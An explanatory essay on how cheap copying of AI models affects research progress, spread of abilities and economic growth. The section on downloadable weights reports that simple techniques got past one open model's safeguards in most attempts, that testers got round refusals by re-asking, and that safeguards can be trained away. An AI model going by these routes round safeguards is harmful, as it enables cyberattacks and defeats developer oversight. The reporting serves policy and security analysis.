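# How the copying of AI systems changes what limits AI progress

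## What does it mean to copy an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs, so whoever holds one can duplicate it and run the duplicates side by side. A company needs only spare computing hardware to add another copy of its AI system, whereas to add a human researcher it has to find someone who has already spent decades growing up and studying. AI companies now use their own systems for part of the research that produces the next ones, so the ease of copying affects how fast AI can improve. The size of that effect depends on what else research needs, and people who have studied the question disagree.

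### Training and weights

Most of these systems are large language models. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random. In training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word fragment (a "token") with the actual one, and adjust the weights to make its predictions slightly better. Later stages of training reward answers that people or automatic checks approve of. The trained model's skills are stored in its weights.

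The finished weights are a file. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes on disc according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is an open-weight model, so anyone may download and run it, and the download is 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 but takes up little more than twice the space, because Moonshot stores each number less precisely. The file fits on one consumer hard drive and would take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

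The same operation takes seconds inside a data centre. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a way to send the trillion weights of an earlier Kimi model, about a terabyte, from the machines that train it to the machines that run it in about 7 seconds, down from 53 with the older method. Moonshot's own tool, *Checkpoint Engine*, puts fresh weights for that model onto thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. These savings matter because some kinds of training change the weights repeatedly, and expensive chips sit idle during each transfer. The speeds depend on very fast links between machines. Loading the same weights from disk takes several minutes.

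### What it costs to make a model, and to run one more copy

Making the file is the expensive part. According to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run in the world cost less than a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions now, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Training runs like these are only a minority of what developers spend on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23 and 12 percent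 of their totals on final runs. All three estimates have wide error bars, but each puts the share for final runs well below half.

When the company starts another copy, it repeats none of that spending and pays only to run the model, which is called inference. The computer first processes the whole request at once and stores the intermediate results in memory. It then produces the answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on all the text before it. That accumulated text (the instructions, any documents, and the model's own earlier output) is the working text of the session, and it holds everything particular to the task. In Kimi K3, it can be up to 1,048,576 tokens long (NVIDIA, 2026), enough for several long novels.

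A copy, or instance, in the sense that matters for research, is one running session with its own task and working text. Copies on the same hardware can share one set of weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes a Kimi model whose weights take up 500 gigabytes, running on a rack of 72 chips. The stored results for one session with 8,000 tokens of working text take up about 280 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. The chips have to read the weights from memory each time they produce a token, but a single reading can serve hundreds of sessions at once. Running one more copy therefore takes some additional memory and a share of the chips' time.

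That share costs money. Epoch AI cites reports that some software engineers at Apple may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the Kimi model. An organisation that runs millions of copies will face a very large bill, but that bill depends on how much it uses them, and it can stop paying at any time. The money spent on making the model, however, has already been spent, no matter how many copies run.

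### The comparison with people

Writers were comparing copyable minds with human workers long before any machine could do research. Hanson (1994), an economist, imagined in *If Uploads Come First* that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run the result as software before anyone worked out how to design an intelligent program from scratch. Such an "upload" could have itself copied, and the copy would not need a childhood or professional training. For example, if even a few uploaded contract lawyers were willing to keep making copies for as long as the work paid, wages in their field would soon drop to the lowest that any of them would accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers would be copies of the same person. As with software, the seller would recover a large initial cost, in this case for training, over many sales.

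*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists copyability among the ways a digital mind might outdo a human one. A child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades to become productive, depending on the work. Raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, not including university. But copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware.

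The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the point to a wider public, listing duplication as one of several advantages of digital minds over biological ones. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* later built on Hanson's book *The Age of Em* to describe "digital people", simulated humans who could be copied like any software and run faster or slower at will. In Karnofsky's account, they would affect growth more than the Duplicator, an imaginary machine for copying ordinary people.

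These writers identified much the same handicaps. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson observed that human brains all run at the same speed, that humans "take decades to build", and that each one needs individual training. The need for individual training is easy to underrate. If a laboratory wants a thousand people to know a new technique, each of them has to spend time learning it. A scientist with thirty years of experience can pass on only what students have time to absorb, and no backup exists if the scientist retires or dies. Developers need to train a model only once for all its copies. If a session crashes or an operator deletes it, the weights are still on the disc.

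Much of this writing concerned simulated brains, so it should be applied with caution to today's models, which work differently. Hanson's uploads would start with the full range of human abilities and keep learning from experience as people do. A language model is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy, and its weights do not change in ordinary use. The argument about copying still holds despite the first difference, but in a weaker form, because copies multiply only the work that the model can do. The second difference affects what a copy carries with it.

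### What a copy inherits

Every copy of a model has all the skills in the model's weights as soon as it starts running. If the model can write good code for a particular chip, so can each copy.

A copy can also inherit working text if the operator chooses. Suppose one copy has spent six hours tracing a fault in a large program. The operator can duplicate the session and start ten copies with the same notes and record of failed attempts, and each can try a different repair. This isn't possible with a human colleague, who would need a briefing and would miss some of it. Hanson's description of uploads closely fits the copied session, since he describes two minds that are identical at the moment of copying and diverge as their experiences differ. Copies of a language model usually diverge within a few words, because the software picks each token partly at random.

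After the split, the copies share nothing new by default. If the third of those ten copies finds the fault, the other nine will keep looking for it. The lesson stays in the third copy's working text until someone passes a written note to the others, restarts them from the successful session, or trains the model further so that the lesson enters the weights. Notes take little effort, but they take up room in the working text of every copy that reads them. Further training reaches all future copies, but it is a separate piece of work, and developers have to decide that the lesson is worth it.

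A copy of an AI system also doesn't include the hardware needed to run it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available". For example, anyone may download Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends running it on a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips (iGeeksBlog, *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*). The weights also come without electricity, the passwords to a company's files, or the data the developers used to train them.

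### More copies, faster copies, better copies

Claims about copying often conflate how many copies are working, how fast each one works, and how good each one is. Bostrom similarly distinguished collective, speed and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to that part of his book, explains the distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking more cakes, baking a cake faster, or baking better cakes.

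When the steps of a job depend on one another, running an AI system faster shortens the job more than running extra copies does. The reading group's example is a search for a single fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the answer ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. Sotala gives the general rule, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* workers in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job finishes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as with one worker. If 90 percent of a job can be split up, a thousand copies will finish it about ten times sooner than one copy would. One copy running a thousand times faster would finish it a thousand times sooner, as long as it didn't have to wait for anything outside itself. Extra copies can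 still make it possible to do a larger job in the same time.

Running a copy faster also takes more hardware. Hanson expected that running an emulated brain twice as fast would cost about twice as much in hardware, and operators of today's models face a similar tradeoff. The more sessions they run on a set of chips, the more slowly each one produces text, so the same hardware can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones.

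Copying a model does not change its quality. If the model lacks some ability, so does every copy. Having many copies can partly make up for this. Karnofsky suggests that a digital person might make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, keep the most successful one, and then copy that. This works when at least one attempt succeeds and there is a reliable way to tell which. Raising the quality of every copy requires training a better model.

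In a prediction quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says a company could use the resources that trained a model to run "millions of instances" of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He is predicting the number of copies, their speed and, with the word "geniuses", their quality. Copying alone provides only the number, but it might also improve quality indirectly, since enough competent copies might do the research that produces a better model.

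### What AI research needs besides researchers

Research labour, the thinking work that people or AI systems put into research, is only one input to AI progress. Another is computing power, which has three uses. Training compute creates a model, experiment compute tests research ideas (often by training small trial models), and inference compute runs finished models and therefore determines how many copies can work at once. To a large extent the same chips can serve all three, so a company that gives more of them to AI systems doing research has fewer left for those systems' experiments. Research also needs training data and time. If a training run takes three months, its final result won't be available sooner because more copies are ready to study it.

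AI companies are rapidly increasing their spending on computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover serving customers as well as research. Even with this spending, chips must be manufactured and data centres must have power before they can be used, and copying an AI system's files does not speed up either process.

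Skilled researchers have always been hard to find. If a company can copy AI systems that do their work, which input to research is then scarce?

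## How fast does copying spread a new ability?

Copies can relieve a shortage of researchers only where someone can run them. The company that trains a model can put it to work the same day. Everyone else has to wait until that company gives them access or another developer builds something as good. In 2026 that wait ranged from hours to many months, depending on the skill and how it spread.

### One ability, from April to October 2026

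Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from end to end by itself. It could find a flaw in a program and turn it into a working break-in, or "exploit". Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*) and offered it for defensive work instead. Defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

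OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5.5 scores 162 and Mythos Preview scores 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Sixteen days is too short for OpenAI to have trained its model in response, and neither company published its weights, so the two evidently reached a similar level of ability separately.

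On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scores 160. Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. After that, anyone could download it. Epoch AI then gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out from the fixes how to attack six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

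A skill that one company had restricted in April was therefore in a public file, at a slightly lower level, less than five months later. Copying gave every defender with access to Mythos Preview, and everyone who downloaded GLM-5.3, the full ability of that model on the first day. The slow part was making another model that could do the same thing.

### Release to every user at once

Most people use AI models that run on a company's machines, while their own computers only send requests and display the answers. When the company swaps in a new model, every user has it from their next request. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model for everyone on ChatGPT, including free users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and no profession has taken up a new technique nearly that fast.

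The company also keeps control. It can watch for misuse, ban a customer, set a price or withdraw the model altogether.

### Downloadable weights

A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that nobody can reverse this step, because people can make further copies, pass them on and run them on private machines that the developer can't monitor. They can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, while none of those techniques worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models, and its testers usually just asked again when DeepSeek's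 V4-Pro refused a task.

Open weights also make a skill cheaper. Any firm with suitable hardware can offer the model to customers, so the developer cannot charge much more than the cost of running it. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also made the least progress, so the saving is smaller than it looks. Over time, the same level of skill also becomes available on more ordinary hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

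### Training one model on another's answers

A developer can also copy some of a model's skill without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. In March 2023, for example, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to turn a small open model into a passable assistant called Alpaca, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model.

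The second model learns only from the answers it sees. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that people rated models trained on ChatGPT's answers highly because the models had picked up its confident style. On tasks those answers did not cover, the models were hardly better than before the training.

The US government made a similar point about Chinese developers in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. It said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had stopped being consistently true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as the main example. Both could be right, because a developer can train a model on another company's answers and then improve it with training of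 its own. The practice sessions that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 are an example of this second kind of training. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the final skill came from each.

Large-scale distillation leaves traces. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that finds such accounts can close them, but it can't take back the answers already collected.

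### Stolen weights

A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original because the files are identical. In the best-known leak so far, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers in February 2023. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker might take weights from a company, from bribing staff to exploiting faults in the software that runs the model.

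Model weights are large files, so a company can gain some protection against theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them and investigating unusual flows. Anthropic adopted such caps in 2025. But a thief who succeeds once can make any number of further copies, though running them still requires chips.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Copies might also combine what each of them learns, in addition to receiving abilities from a finished model. The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton sets out this idea in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). A brain's knowledge depends on its particular wiring, so it can pass that knowledge on only by having another brain imitate what it does, which is slow. In identical digital models, each weight has the same role in every copy, so thousands of copies can study different data and then average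 what they have learned.

Suppose *n* copies start from the same weights, *w*. Each reads its own data and computes the small change to the weights that would improve its predictions: Δ₁ for one copy, Δ₂ for the next, and so on. The copies exchange these changes, and all of them move to

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/*n*.

The copies are still identical, and each has learned from the data the others read. If each update is small, the result is about the same as if a single model had read everything. Developers already train large models this way across thousands of chips. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. He usually puts a spoken sentence at about a hundred bits, so one exchange would carry about as much information as ten billion sentences.

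The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel extended this to AI workers in 2025. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines companies that copy their best AI employees and everything those employees know, then merge what the copies learn. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* considers a model that could learn on the job as people do. If its copies held jobs all over the economy, its developer could combine what they all learned in one model, which Patel argues might soon become superintelligent even if nobody improved the underlying algorithms again.

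The condition in that argument is demanding, and Patel wrote the essay largely to explain why it had not been met. An employee usually gets much better at a job over the first six months, but a language model has to rely on notes. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions.

Even if each copy did learn on the job, combining the results could be difficult. Averaging works well in training because the copies exchange their changes after every small step. After months in different jobs, the copies' weights would differ much more. Suppose work in a law firm raises a certain weight by 0.3 and work in a laboratory lowers it by 0.3. The average change is zero, so averaging erases both changes. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand learns something, the average keeps a thousandth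 of the change. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) documented this sort of interference in *TIES-Merging*, between models trained separately on different tasks. They reduced it by discarding the smallest changes and, where the rest disagreed about whether to raise or lower a weight, keeping only those in the direction with the larger total change.

Results are more encouraging when the copies do similar work. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged several versions of an image model that had been trained for the same task with different settings, and the average was often more accurate than the best single version. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues let eight groups of machines train a language model separately for 500 steps at a time. The model performed as well as one trained with constant communication between machines. Neither experiment tested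 anything close to the thousands of different jobs in Patel's scenario.

A developer can avoid the merging problem by collecting records of what the copies did and training one model on all of them. This takes computing power, and someone has to separate the good lessons from the bad. The developer also needs customers' consent, which many businesses refuse. The copies would then get the pooled lessons only with each new version of the model.

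### How long rivals take to catch up

The usual measure of how AI spreads between developers is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each important open-weight release and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

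Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months for early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months for the length of task that models can handle. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months in October. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

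Part of the disagreement comes from how the lag is measured. Barry's figure compares GLM-5.3 in mid-October with closed models from March and April. Raschka's method would count from the release of GPT-5.5 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, a lag of only about four months. The choice of test also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't prepare a model for a test they haven't seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to new work.

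A model can also be close behind on average but far behind in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index, but it scored 32.2 percent in a US government evaluation of cyberattack skills, where the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Within weeks, Z.ai released a model that was far more capable at cyberattacks. A lag of "three months" or "seven months" is therefore a rough average over skills that spread at quite different speeds.

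The gaps are even shorter among the richest companies. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google's best public model was three points behind. These companies have similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read many of the same papers, so they often develop the same ability at nearly the same time without copying each other.

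### Available is not the same as adopted

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that figures like these are little help in predicting how soon AI will change the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is limited by how fast organisations can change their habits, staff and rules. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and production around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further, and with reason. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

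Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust user counts as a measure of adoption. In a 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

Events at OpenAI in 2025 support them. Free users of ChatGPT could switch on a slower, more capable "reasoning" model from January, but OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in August that fewer than 1 percent of them did so on a given day. After GPT-5 began to make the choice automatically, the share rose to 7 percent within days. Hundreds of millions of people could already reach a better model with one click, but a change on the company's own computers increased daily use more in a week than the button had in six months.

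The figures for 2026 are also mixed. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, a little over three years after launch, which is very fast by the standard of any earlier technology. Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 18 percent said around the turn of the year that they used AI in any part of their work, though the share was higher among large firms. Researchers' uptake seems closer to that of individuals than that of firms. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day, although more said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold,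 which predicts protein shapes.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about organisations, but their argument fits hospitals and factories better than AI companies. A developer that uses its own model to write its own code needs no regulator's approval and no customer's trust, and a failed experiment wastes computing time but injures nobody. Most of the obstacles they describe slow the adoption of AI in the wider economy, and fewer of them slow its use in AI research.

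### Deliberate and physical brakes

Developers sometimes slow the spread of an ability on purpose. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for it. Anthropic could easily copy the model, but it chose who could use which of the model's skills.

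Restrictions of this kind last only until someone publishes a comparable model. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview are an example of what defenders can do in that time. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore went too far in concluding, as early as June, that the restrictions had lost their point. A government could lengthen the delay by banning open-weight releases, but according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

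The supply of chips also limits how fast a new ability spreads. Anthropic introduced weekly limits on subscribers' use of Claude in August 2025, after some customers had kept its coding tool running around the clock. A company short of chips has to ration access, raise prices or let the service slow down. The chips are also unevenly spread. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A laboratory in a country with few chips can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as one in California, but it can run far fewer copies. The amount of computing power added each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, but adding it still takes much longer than copying a file.

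### What this means for forecasts

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI system to manage some research job by the middle of 2028. Widespread use would come later, because the developer first has to release the model, or others have to match it. Someone also has to build it into a usable tool and find the chips to run it, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Copying removes the time needed to raise and train each additional worker, but it doesn't shorten delays such as a hospital's approval process.

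The total wait depends heavily on who the user is. Attackers without privileged access waited almost five months for a model that could build exploits, and nearly all of that was the time Z.ai needed to produce its own model. A hospital might wait years for a diagnostic tool that already works. The developer hardly waits at all, because it has the weights first and can use them in its own research before the public knows the model exists. As Raschka points out, laboratories may reach a given score with private models well before they release one. A forecast of AI progress that starts from the public release date may therefore start too late.

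## Why has the number of people limited research?

For most of history, the only way to get more research done was to have more people do it. Economists who study long-run growth have built a theory around this, in which technology comes from people's ideas, everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and each further improvement takes more people than the last. The theory also helps us work out what would change if anyone could copy a researcher.

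### One idea can serve everyone

Only one farmer at a time can drive a particular tractor, but any number of farmers can use the same method of rotating crops. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) calls things like this method "nonrival" because one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's.

In Romer's example, a company spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times as much storage as the original one, so doubling every input, including design time, would more than double the output.

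*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains why average income depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person. To give a million workers a computer each, manufacturers have to build a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once. If a world with twice as many people has twice as many researchers, everyone in it gains from the extra discoveries.

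Romer contrasts a design with a skill, such as the ability to add. Someone who can add can't be in two places at once, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and the skill disappears when its owner dies. Economists call such skills human capital. Romer argues that growth depends on human capital rather than on population, since a large country with little education may do hardly any research.

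A trained AI system has features of both human capital and a design. Its ability to do research serves as human capital, but it is stored in a file that the owner can copy as cheaply as a design. The hardware it runs on is still rival, because computing time spent on one copy is not available to another.

### Each improvement takes more researchers

In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology improving at a constant percentage rate indefinitely. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption. They measured the productivity of research by dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the pay of highly educated workers.

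By this measure, American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth fell by a little under half. Growth would have risen 23-fold too if research had stayed as productive as before, so research had become about 41 times less productive. Its productivity halved roughly every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

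Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in narrower fields. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for most crops, and at more than 85 percent of the listed companies in the sample. For some cancers, research productivity rose between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s before it fell, so a young field may have an easier period before the decline begins.

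### The growth equation

Economists describe both findings with one equation:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per year.
- R is research output, the combined result of all research effort at a given time. For human research, the usual measure is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication penalty. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the pace of progress. If it is below 1, doubling R less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers repeat each other's work.
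- β (beta) is idea difficulty. The larger it is, the more research each further percentage gain takes as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

For growth to be steady, the right-hand side has to stay constant. If research output grows at a rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ g_R a year. Meanwhile A^(−β) shrinks at β g_A a year. The two cancel when λ g_R = β g_A, so the steady growth rate is

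g_A = λ g_R / β.

If λ = 1 and β = 2, and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, then technology grows by 4/2 = 2 percent a year. Each year's 2 percent gain makes the next percentage gain about 4 percent harder, and the 4 percent increase in researchers makes up for it.

If the number of researchers stays constant and growth starts at the same 2 percent, technology after *t* years is √(1 + 0.04*t*) times its starting level. The growth rate is then 2/(1 + 0.04*t*) percent, which keeps falling but never reaches zero. It is 1 percent after 25 years and 0.4 percent after a century. After that century, technology has a little more than doubled, whereas steady growth of 2 percent would have multiplied it by more than seven.

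A one-off increase in researchers raises growth only temporarily. Suppose their number is growing by 4 percent a year and then suddenly doubles. Technology's growth rate jumps from 2 to 4 percent a year, then falls back as the easier discoveries run out, with half the increase gone after about ten years. In the long run, technology is about 41 percent more advanced than it would have been, but its growth rate is back to 2 percent. A single large batch of AI copies would have the same effect. To raise growth permanently, the number of copies would have to keep growing, and faster than the number of researchers grew before.

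How long a burst lasts depends heavily on β, which varies widely between fields. Assuming λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.4 for the American economy, between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn, and only 0.2 for computer chips. The figure for chips is low because research productivity fell slowly relative to how fast the technology advanced. Productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while transistor density grew by about 35 percent, and 7/35 is 0.2. Chip research was therefore an unusually good place to add researchers.

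Some of the disagreement over whether ideas are "getting harder to find" is about definitions. An essay published by the OECD cites American corn yields, which rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year after 1980 while the amount of agricultural research stayed roughly constant. That is 1.5 percent growth from a base of 100 bushels, but only 1 percent from a base of 150. Bloom and colleagues count this as ideas getting harder to find because the percentage fell, but measured in bushels, the yearly gain did not change. In the equation, steady gains in bushels from a constant number of researchers mean that β is exactly 1. The estimate of β for the whole economy is well above 1, so there ideas are getting harder to find under either definition.

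### A million years of population

Good data on growth in modern economies covers only about a century. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) instead studied all of human history, using population as a stand-in for technology.

If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and technology improves twice as fast. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence, so whenever better techniques allowed the land to feed more people, the population grew to the new limit. Population therefore grew about as fast as technology allowed. If both points hold, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

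Over most of history, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer calculates that population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, when there were only a few million people. It grew by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600, and by about 2 percent in the 1960s, when there were more than three billion people. Each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point more annual growth.

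The early population figures are rough guesses, and many things besides population changed over the same period. Kremer's other test partly avoids these problems. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have developed technology faster, because they could hold more people. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, when Columbus's voyages had just restored contact.

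| Region | Land area (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

The larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer points out that if size had nothing to do with technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

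But four regions are a very small sample. Europe and Asia also had more plants and animals suited to farming, which could explain part of their lead. And Kremer's simple model predicts far fewer people in the Americas than actually lived there. Still, the Tasmanian case is hard to explain unless population size played some role, since a few thousand people have to preserve every skill as well as invent new ones.

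Kremer argues that the population that matters is that of everyone in contact, because ideas spread between countries. Belgium is rich because it can use techniques from the whole world, not because Belgians invented most of them. This is his answer to the objection that China and India have long had enormous populations without leading modern technology. Education and institutions then determine how many of the people in contact can do research. This agrees with Romer's view that human capital is what counts, and is why the equation contains R rather than the number of people alive.

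### When the population stops growing

Kremer's pattern ended in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Fertility in most rich countries is now below the roughly two children per woman needed to keep the population constant.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what would happen if this continued. Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year and the population begins to shrink by 1 percent a year. Each generation then has fewer researchers, and they face harder problems. With values of β taken from Bloom and colleagues, income per person levels off only 60 to 90 percent above where it started, and technology takes roughly a century to get halfway to its final level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. If the population stays constant instead,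 income per person has no such ceiling, though its growth keeps slowing.

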